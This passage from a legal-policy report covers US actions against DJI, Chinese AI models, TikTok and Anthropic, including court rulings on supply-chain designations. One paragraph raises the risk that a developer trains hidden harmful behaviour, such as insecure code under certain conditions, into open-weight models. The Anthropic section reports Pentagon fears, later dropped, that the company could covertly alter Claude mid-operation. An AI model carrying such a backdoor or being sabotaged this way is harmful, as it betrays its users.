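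The facts did not support DJI's claims. DJI had lost two large American customers, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But it said it was still the market leader, and one estimate gave it 90 per cent of the world's consumer market. The court contrasted DJI with a dairy company that had sold almost entirely to the government and had effectively gone out of business because of an official finding of dishonesty. If DJI had made Hesai's argument, it would very likely have won.

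DJI also disputed the evidence that it received Chinese state help. The Pentagon relied on a news article reporting that a state planning body had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "national enterprise technology centres", and that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI said it had never received any benefit from that status. The court let the Pentagon infer that it had, because a judge reviewing an agency's findings asks only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence. DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan or Nokia Bell, which it said had the same status. The court said officials need not investigate every similar company before listing one.

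DJI did win one argument on appeal. The Pentagon's report had a section on how DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. The district judge relied instead on facts from elsewhere in the record. Because only the agency's own reasons count, and nobody outside the government knew them, the appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to read the secret version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it. DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

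Under these rulings, a listed company has a good chance of forcing the Pentagon to hear it but a poor chance of disproving the finding. A hearing could still greatly help a company with a strong answer to the evidence, since officials might drop a weak case once they have to defend it. To stay in business in the United States, a company would also need to deal with measures that no court in these cases reviewed. In December 2025, for example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones to its list of equipment that threatens national security, so it can no longer approve new DJI models for sale to anyone.

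### Chinese AI models

Governments have mostly treated Chinese AI models as they first treated Kaspersky, by banning them from government computers. Texas banned DeepSeek's chatbot from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within weeks. Australia banned it from federal government devices. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, which affected private users as well.

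Members of Congress from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. It would stop federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries without special approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. The executive branch again acted before Congress did. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. American companies may use any models they like, according to a July CNBC report quoted by Slashdot.

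Many American companies choose Chinese AI models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Most of these models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and the coding tool Cursor built its own model on one from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

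Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, used these three companies as the case studies in a report published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. The report makes 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen want Congress or the administration to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. They also want a national programme to build American open-weight models.

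The proposed ban on using Chinese models in contract work is narrower than section 889. A contractor could keep using a Chinese model for its other customers, whereas a clause copied from section 889 would make it give up either the model or its government contracts. The difference matters to SpaceX, a large federal contractor that bought Cursor in August. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, so a non-binding report has already had some effect on private business.

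Uren finds the report vague about the danger. The report warns that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but he points out that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks the files before use. Uren is more worried that American developers will lose the market to cheaper rivals, and he thinks the chairmen's best idea is to build an American alternative.

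The Kaspersky precedent supports a ban on DeepSeek's own app much better than a ban on downloaded weights. The app sends users' data to a company under Chinese jurisdiction, and that company can change the software at any time. A business that runs open weights on its own computers sends the developer nothing and receives no updates unless it chooses to. The remaining risk is that the developer trained harmful behaviour into the model, such as writing insecure code in certain circumstances. That is hard to rule out, but it differs from Commerce's finding about Kaspersky, and officials would need evidence for it.

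### Which tools reach private customers

| Tool | Whom it restricts | Can private customers still buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security directive | Most federal civilian agencies | Yes |
| Act naming one supplier, such as section 1634 | The whole federal government | Yes |
| Section 889 | Federal agencies and the companies that contract with them | Yes, if they do not want federal contracts |
| Section 1260H list | The departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy | Yes, though the listing discourages them |
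| FCC equipment list | Makers of devices that need FCC approval | Only models already approved |
| Commerce's Entity List | Companies exporting American goods and technology to the supplier | Yes, but the supplier may lose American parts |
| Commerce's supply-chain rules | The supplier and companies that resell its products | No |

Commerce would therefore be the obvious agency to stop private companies from using Chinese models. Its supply-chain rules cover AI, and the Kaspersky ban included Kaspersky software built into other companies' products, which would be a precedent for tools like Cursor's. A ban on hosted services would be fairly easy to enforce, because the developer or an American cloud company has to run them. A ban on open weights would be harder to enforce, because many users already have copies and Commerce would have to pursue them, which it did not do in the Kaspersky case.

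A ban on a foreign model with published weights would also be harder to justify legally. Commerce would need to show a foreign interest in the model. In the Kaspersky case it relied on a Russian company's intellectual property, but a developer may have no intellectual property left in weights it has published. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and someone who downloads a free model could claim that exemption more easily than a Kaspersky customer could.

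## TikTok: emergency orders and a forced sale

In 2020 President Trump tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under IEEPA, but federal judges blocked him because of the law's exemption for informational materials. In 2024 Congress addressed the same main concern with a statute that ordered a sale or a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

### How a president declares an economic emergency

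The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency but does not itself give the president any emergency powers. The president signs a declaration, names the statutes he means to use, publishes the declaration and notifies Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which presidents routinely do. Congress can end it sooner, but only by a joint resolution that the president may veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

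IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The president may then regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". Presidents often use this power to block, or freeze, property. Nobody may move the money in a blocked bank account without a licence, but the owner keeps title to it.

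Congress added a separate power to take ownership of foreign property in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. The president can use it only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by foreigners, and only against the property of people, groups or countries he finds took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used it in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state money held in American banks. In peacetime, IEEPA lets a president shut down a foreign company's American business but not acquire it.

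The Act also lists things the president may not regulate "directly or indirectly". From the start, these included personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted the history of the other main exemption in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). In 1988, after the government had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, Congress exempted the import and export of informational materials. In 1994 it extended the exemption to every "format or medium of transmission", which now includes the internet.

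### The 2020 orders

On 6 August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on certain dealings with ByteDance, TikTok's parent company in Beijing. He relied on the emergency over foreign technology that he had declared in 2019, which the Commerce Department later used against Kaspersky. He said China could use the app to obtain data on more than 100 million American users, spread propaganda and censor criticism.

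The Commerce Department listed five kinds of prohibited dealings. From 27 September, app stores could not offer TikTok or its updates. From 12 November, other companies could not host the app, help deliver its videos, arrange to carry its traffic or build its code into their own software. The list did not restrict users, so the government argued that it was regulating only contracts between businesses.

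Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban a few hours before it was due to start. He reasoned that the prohibitions were meant to reduce the number of American users to zero. Because those users exchanged films, photographs, art and news, he found that the government was at least indirectly regulating informational materials.

On 30 October, in a case brought by TikTok users, a judge in Pennsylvania blocked all five prohibitions because they would have stopped over 100 million Americans from sharing material with each other and with users abroad. Nichols blocked the remaining four on 7 December, but he looked at the government's purpose instead of the effect. Under his test, a rule that burdens the exchange of information only as a side effect is lawful. For example, an appeals court had upheld a ban on travel to Cuba, even though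 it kept a businessman from importing Cuban posters, because the aim was to deprive Cuba of hard currency. But in its memorandum, Commerce gave stopping propaganda as a goal and defined the data it wanted to keep from China to include the users' posts ("text, images, video, and audio").

Nichols also held that the exemption for personal communications probably applied. The government had argued that messages on TikTok transfer something of value because the company profits from carrying them. He pointed out that telephone companies also profit from calls, which Congress had exempted by name.

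In a new case, almost any IEEPA ban on an app that carries users' content would fail if courts looked at the ban's effect, but officials could try again with a better record if courts looked at its purpose. According to ASIL's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, the government argued on appeal that its real target was metadata, not the content of posts. The Biden administration withdrew the prohibitions in June 2021, before any appeals court had chosen between the two tests.

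Trump had also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. He relied on the foreign-investment law that CFIUS applies, citing ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, an app with many American users. The exemption in IEEPA does not limit that law. ByteDance challenged the order, and in February 2021 the D.C. Circuit paused the case for negotiations. ByteDance offered security measures, but officials judged them inadequate, and the talks stalled.

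### The 2024 statute

Congress could go further because IEEPA's exemptions limit only the president's actions under that statute. Congress can pass a new law with different terms, provided the law is constitutional. In April 2024, it passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act with large majorities from both parties.

The Act names ByteDance and TikTok, along with their subsidiaries and successors. The president can add other apps if a foreign adversary controls the company behind them, they have more than a million monthly users who create and share content, and he finds a significant security threat after giving public notice. The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Control includes a stake of 20 per cent or more held by people or companies based there.

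ByteDance had 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to complete a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that no adversary would control the app afterwards and that the American business would have no "operational relationship" with its former owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

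The penalties are aimed at companies that distribute or host TikTok, which have assets in the United States even if the app's owner does not. These companies face civil fines of up to $5,000 per user, according to the journalist Charlie Savage. An app store that had supplied all 170 million of TikTok's American users could be fined up to $850 billion.

ByteDance, TikTok and a group of users sued. The D.C. Circuit rejected their claims, including arguments that the Act was a bill of attainder and an uncompensated taking. On the takings claim, the court found no total loss of value because ByteDance could sell TikTok.

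### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered only the free speech claim and unanimously upheld the Act, a week after hearing the case and two days before the deadline. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. A law that targets speech for its content must usually pass a very strict test, while a law with some other aim only has to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

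The justices applied the easier test because Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from China, regardless of what users said on the app. ByteDance could not have escaped the law by showing different videos. TikTok could collect the names, photographs and job titles in a user's phone contacts, including those of people who had never used the app. Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand over that data.

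TikTok's best argument on the facts was that China was unlikely to make it hand over user data, because China had better ways to gather intelligence. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China might do so, finding it a reasonable inference from substantial evidence even if China had not yet obtained any data this way. It also held that Congress did not have to choose the mildest measure available, such as disclosure rules, and noted that TikTok could continue under a new owner.

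The government's other reason for the Act, a fear that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw, was harder to defend because it concerned content. The Court avoided the issue by finding that Congress would have passed the Act over data concerns alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, objected that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

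### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline for several hours on the weekend of the deadline. Trump, who had changed his mind about the app, took office on 20 January 2025 and told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He postponed the deadline five times, according to The Week's *TikTok finalizes deal creating US version* (2026), and the last pause ran until 23 January 2026. The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, on certain conditions, and Trump did not claim in his orders that they had been met.

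Because the fines were so large, app stores wanted more protection than an order that a later president could cancel. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and at least eight other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok* (2025) quotes her as "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over their dealings with TikTok during the pauses. No court has decided whether this promise would bind a later administration.

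Bondi argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, calls this a radical theory that would let presidents nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever those are inconvenient. Prosecutors have wide discretion over which cases to bring, and a sale of this size takes time to negotiate. But Bondi went well beyond postponing cases when she told companies in advance that they would never owe anything. The president was also acting against a statute, which is when his power is weakest, according to Justice Jackson.

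By not enforcing the law, Trump gained bargaining power that Congress had not planned to give him. ByteDance, the companies that served TikTok and anyone hoping to buy it depended on his continued goodwill.

### The terms of the sale

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, in a deal that The Week values at $14 billion. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15 per cent of the new company. Eight other investors hold about 35 per cent between them. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the Act's limit. A White House official said that China had also approved the sale, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* (2026). ByteDance needed that approval because China had put recommendation algorithms under export control in 2020.

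It is doubtful whether the sale ended the operational relationship. The new company is retraining the algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle checks the source code, but the company started from ByteDance's algorithm and the American app still works with the global one. Members of Congress from both parties asked whether the algorithm was free of Chinese influence, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress* (2026). However, the Act left the president to decide whether the sale ended the relationship, and Trump had approved the plan in September 2025.

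Two shareholders in TikTok's rivals Alphabet and Meta sued in March 2026 over the extensions and the sale. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a filing by their lawyers, alleges that ByteDance can still push propaganda to American users and take their data, and mentions that a whistleblower wants to join the case. In May the government asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss the case, arguing that the investors had sued too late and lacked standing because they had no personal injury that a court could remedy (summarised in MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal*, 2026). The standing argument is a serious obstacle, since the investors have to show that keeping TikTok open reduced the value of their shares.

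The administration has since treated the matter as closed. A 2022 law bans TikTok from government devices if "an entity owned by ByteDance" provides it. In July the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that "owned" means controlled, so ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake in the new company does not count. That reading is plausible, but the office relied on a letter from the company's own lawyer for its facts about the company's independence. In August the White House budget director allowed the app back on government devices (Vought, *Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026).

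### The tariff ruling and broad readings of IEEPA

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then put tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. The government relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation.

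Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax. IEEPA lists nine verbs for what the president may do, and none refers to tariffs or duties. No president had found a tariff power in the Act in almost half a century. Roberts and two other justices added that the clear-authorisation rule from *West Virginia v. EPA* has no exception for emergencies. The other three in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so the part of his opinion on that rule is not binding. The Court did not set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports or rule on whether the emergencies were real.

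The ruling leaves the usual sanctions alone, since "block" and "prohibit" are among the powers IEEPA lists. But it makes it harder for the government to use IEEPA to obtain money or shares for itself. For example, an order that let an AI developer sell abroad only if it paid the Treasury part of its revenue would look much like a tax.

The government's best basis for demanding a model is the phrase "direct and compel" in IEEPA, which, together with "transfer", could mean that the president may order a developer to hand over its weights. The Supreme Court relied on IEEPA in *Dames & Moore* when it upheld an order making American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets, as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. But those assets belonged to Iran, and the president was carrying out a settlement with Iran. If the same words let the government take a private company's property for its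 own use, Congress would hardly have needed to add a separate power to take title during hostilities.

### An American-owned developer

If an AI developer owned and run by Americans refuses a demand from the Pentagon, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president no power over the refusal, because the refusal is not a foreign threat and the developer's sales to American customers involve no foreign interest.

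A president could still restrict the developer's foreign business. A contract with a French bank is property in which a foreign national has an interest, and a president could describe the theft or copying of American models as a threat from abroad. In 2023, President Biden set a precedent for using IEEPA on American companies' AI dealings by restricting their investment in Chinese AI firms.

A ban on serving foreign users would face a challenge under the exemption for informational materials, because a chatbot's answers are text and images that cross the border. Under the Pennsylvania judge's test, the developer would have a strong case. Under Nichols's test, the government would argue that it aimed to keep a dangerous capability from foreigners and that any loss of information was a side effect. That argument is hard to sustain for a product that delivers only information. The exemption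 does not cover some exports that the government already controls for security reasons, so officials would probably prefer the export-control law they used against Anthropic in June 2026.

Congress could pass a statute naming the developer, but *TikTok v. Garland* would provide little support for it. The Court relied on a foreign adversary's ability to demand TikTok's user data, and no such adversary controls an American-owned company. If the record showed that Congress objected to what the model says, or to the company's public stance on military AI, the developer could ask for strict scrutiny, which the Court did not apply to the TikTok law.

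### A developer with a large foreign shareholder

If a Chinese company owned 30 per cent of the same developer, the president could declare an emergency, or use an existing one, and freeze the stake under IEEPA. The shareholder would then need a licence to sell its shares, collect dividends or vote, while the developer carried on as before. This is the most precise remedy if the concern is Chinese influence over the company.

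Freezing the developer's own assets would be more drastic and harder to justify. Under Treasury practice, sanctions on a shareholder extend automatically to a company only if sanctioned owners hold at least half of it. The president could name the developer separately, but the developer would argue that shareholders do not own a company's assets. The government would respond that courts have read the statutory phrase "any interest" broadly in cases about charities accused of financing terrorism.

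The government can use CFIUS to force a sale if the shareholder's purchase was of a kind the committee may review. Officials can review an old purchase that nobody submitted, as they did with the purchase of Musical.ly. The CFIUS process has no general exemption for information, and the president could order the shareholder to sell its stake without affecting the rest of the company.

The 2024 Act would be harder to use. A 30 per cent Chinese stake exceeds its ownership limit, but the Act covers apps on which users share content with each other. It would probably apply to a video generator with a public feed, but probably not to a chatbot that people use privately. To cover the chatbot, Congress would have to amend the Act or pass a new one naming the developer. *TikTok v. Garland* would strongly support a new statute, because people tell chatbots things about their health, work and relationships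 that would interest an intelligence service at least as much as a contact list.

If the shareholder were an Emirati fund such as MGX, the 2024 Act would not apply, and a court would be less likely to accept that the fund's government might misuse the data. IEEPA and the CFIUS law apply to investors from any foreign country, but the president would still need to identify a credible threat.

A forced sale would end the shareholder's influence but would not recover any model weights it had already copied. It would also give the president a say in who owns the developer next. TikTok's buyers included Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump. A developer's other owners might find a new shareholder chosen that way more difficult to work with than the old one.

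## The ban on Anthropic under the Pentagon's own procurement law

IEEPA gives a president no power over an American-owned developer that turns down the Pentagon's terms. When Anthropic rejected those terms in February 2026, the administration instead shut it out as a supplier, first in two social media posts and then under Section 3252, the Pentagon's own power to exclude suppliers. Anthropic sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued.

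### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the 5 p.m. deadline Hegseth had set, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and that the government would "not do business with them again", but he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out Claude. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that period.

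A little over an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and said he was directing the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that, with immediate effect, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither man cited a statute.

Lin's March opinion, the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), gives examples of how far the two posts went. Under Trump's order, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website. Under Hegseth's, a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defence contractor. Read literally, Hegseth's order also covered companies that sell to Anthropic, such as Amazon and Google, which rent computers to it and have Pentagon cloud contracts.

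Agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The State Department told staff in a message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". By late March, six agencies had ended contracts or stopped using the technology, and ten more still had Anthropic tools, according to a company declaration reported in FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*.

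The formal designation came on 3 March, in two letters that Anthropic received the next day. One relied on Section 4713, the government-wide law, and Anthropic challenged it separately in Washington. The other relied on Section 3252 and barred the company from being a contractor or subcontractor on procurements for national security systems. This exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date, and Anthropic had thirty days to appeal to the Pentagon. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into every contract with defence companies.

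More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### What Section 3252 allows

Congress wrote this power into the defence act for 2011 because it feared that global supply chains had exposed the Pentagon to attack through the equipment it bought. The act defines supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a covered system, maliciously plant an unwanted function in it, or otherwise undermine it, in order to spy on it or disrupt it. A covered system is a national security system, such as one used for intelligence, for commanding forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat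 as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

Section 3252 allows the Defense Secretary to keep a risky supplier out of these systems and out of the information technology that goes into them. He may not use it to bar the supplier from other agencies or to make defence contractors drop it in unrelated work. The rules also exclude equipment that a contractor buys only incidentally to a contract.

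Before he excludes anyone, he and his officials have to take several steps:

1. The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence assesses the risk, and other senior officials make a joint recommendation on that basis.
2. The Secretary consults procurement officials.
3. He determines in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
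4. He notifies committees of Congress, explains the risk, and tells them which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

The supplier has no part in this process, and the Secretary may limit what he discloses about his decision. Lin thought Congress left out the usual hearing because it expected the targets to be foreign enemies, who mostly have no due process rights. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

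### The Pentagon's evidence

The written justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, signed on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's limits. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his account, the danger grew as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, became hostile in the press, and finally, through its leadership, questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation.

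That last charge concerned an unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor. The Pentagon's files did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the ethics of the mission. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before 27 February that he had no objection to it.

The government dropped its technical argument during the lawsuit. It did not rebut Anthropic's sworn evidence that the company cannot alter an installed model and that the model cannot change by itself. A new version is installed only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested and approved it. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of future updates. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI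 model, and its remaining objection was that it did not trust the company.

On 4 March, the morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a newsletter post by thezvi that is sympathetic to Anthropic, prints the message. "I think we are very close here," Michael wrote. The only change he still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in the clause on bulk data collection. The email suggests that Michael did not expect sabotage. An official can negotiate with a supplier he distrusts, but better contract wording would not protect the Pentagon from a company that meant to sabotage its software.

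Lin also noted that officials had been discussing joint work on Mythos since April, and that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using the model.

### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way even without the speech.

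Government lawyers argued that a dispute over contract terms involves no speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei's essay, interview and public statement were about how far the state should use AI for surveillance and killing. The Supreme Court had accepted in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case on union fees, that bargaining with a government can raise matters of great public concern.

Most of the evidence of motive came from officials' own statements. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Trump and Hegseth had accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to refer to public pressure, since the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. She also saw little reason to announce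 a penalty on social media before starting the paperwork, except to make an example of the company.

The government's best reply was that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The ultimatum of 24 February supports this, because Hegseth threatened the designation for rejecting his terms, not for talking to journalists. Lin answered that the same limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a doubt about the company, and that the first mention of a supply-chain risk came after newspapers had reported the dispute.

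She also read a government filing as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the ban by accepting the terms. This inference is the weakest step in her reasoning. In the filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, but it did not admit that the Pentagon would have blacklisted a company that had just agreed to its demands. An appeals court could take the ultimatum at face value and find that the refusal alone caused the ban. The government would then have to explain why a law about sabotage covers a refusal to sign a contract.

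The government also argued for a test that would be easier for it to meet. When it acts as an employer or a customer, courts weigh the speaker's rights against its interest in running its operations well. The test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had sacked a teacher for a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court extended it to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), about a rubbish haulier who had criticised county officials. Lin held that the test did not apply here, because the government had forbidden other companies to deal with Anthropic, which a customer does not do.

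She added that the government would lose on that test as well, because a permanent ban at agencies with no security role went far beyond what was needed to guard against a hypothetical act of sabotage. At the hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not give a yes or no answer.

### The lack of notice

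Anthropic's due process claim met the stigma-plus test, as Hesai had nine days earlier, because Anthropic was given a damaging label and also lost any right to be considered for federal work. The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma because its revenue was growing fast by the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in March, before most of that growth.

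As in Hesai's case, the Pentagon gave no specific reason for skipping advance notice, and Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Notice would also have helped the Pentagon, because Michael's main fear rested on a mistake about how Claude works that the company could have corrected in a single reply. The government could not cite secrecy as a reason for skipping notice either, because it filed its entire record on the public docket.

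Lin accepted that the Pentagon can often use Section 3252 without warning the supplier, because many targets will be foreign or openly hostile. Her ruling protects a domestic company that does substantial federal business and poses no immediate danger.

### Why the designation broke the statute

Michael had argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto", which met the definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin held that Congress had aimed the definition at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. She reasoned that if a supplier became an adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly, the statute would no longer limit the Secretary. The government asked her to defer to its prediction of the risk, but she said that even with the greatest deference, nothing in the record gave reason to suspect secret sabotage.

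The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were not available, but nobody had recorded which ones he considered, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for AI risks, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule. Government lawyers called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

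She also found that the official reasons looked like a pretext, like those the Supreme Court rejected in the 2019 census case. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael supplied the reasons the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court let officials start with a preferred outcome, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

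These statutory findings are harder to challenge than the finding on speech, because most of them rest on the Pentagon's own documents. The Washington judges who later upheld the other designation said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to the Associated Press article *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The contractor boycott

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers asked Lin to ignore that part of his post, arguing that he could not have meant to do something he had no power to do.

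She refused. The head of the department had issued the order without qualification, nobody had withdrawn it, and in March the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* also gives the Pentagon wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the order by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already advised military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The government no longer defended the boycott, but a court order against it was still worth having, because a contractor that lost a bid for ignoring the boycott might never have found out why.

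### The other agencies and the claim Anthropic lost

Under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may impose a sanction only if the law authorises it. The agencies that had dropped Claude described this as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin looked at what they had said at the time, which was that they were carrying out the president's order. Since that order violated the Constitution, she ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies:

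- the Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments,
- the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management,
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

Five more agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, won on this claim because they had taken only interim steps. Another four, including the Federal Reserve Board, had taken no action and won on every claim.

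Anthropic lost completely on only one argument, the one that had succeeded for the steelmakers in 1952. The company argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president power to order every agency to drop a supplier. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement laws in passing, but under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) a claim that the president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim.

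The outcome makes sense because Truman had taken control of private property, whereas Trump told his own subordinates what not to buy, and a president has far more authority over subordinates than over private property. A future president might therefore be able to order the whole government to stop buying from a developer, if he had a lawful reason and gave the company the required notice.

### What the judgment changed

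Lin cancelled the Section 3252 designation, the contractor boycott and the agencies' orders, and permanently barred the government from carrying them out. The government had asked her to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon repaired it, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. She declined, because the Pentagon's errors here went beyond procedure and because it had operated under her preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm. She also refused to delay the new injunction by a week.

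National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) says that each of Lin's main grounds, on speech, notice and the statute, would support the relief by itself. That is true of the designation but not of the government-wide ban, which Trump did not issue under Section 3252 and which Lin struck down only on constitutional grounds. If an appeals court rejected her findings on both speech and notice, the ban could take effect again even if the designation did not.

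Her judgment did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which stayed in force. In September Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk", a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the company and the government as "in tune together", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*.

### The argument that Lin gave the Pentagon too little room

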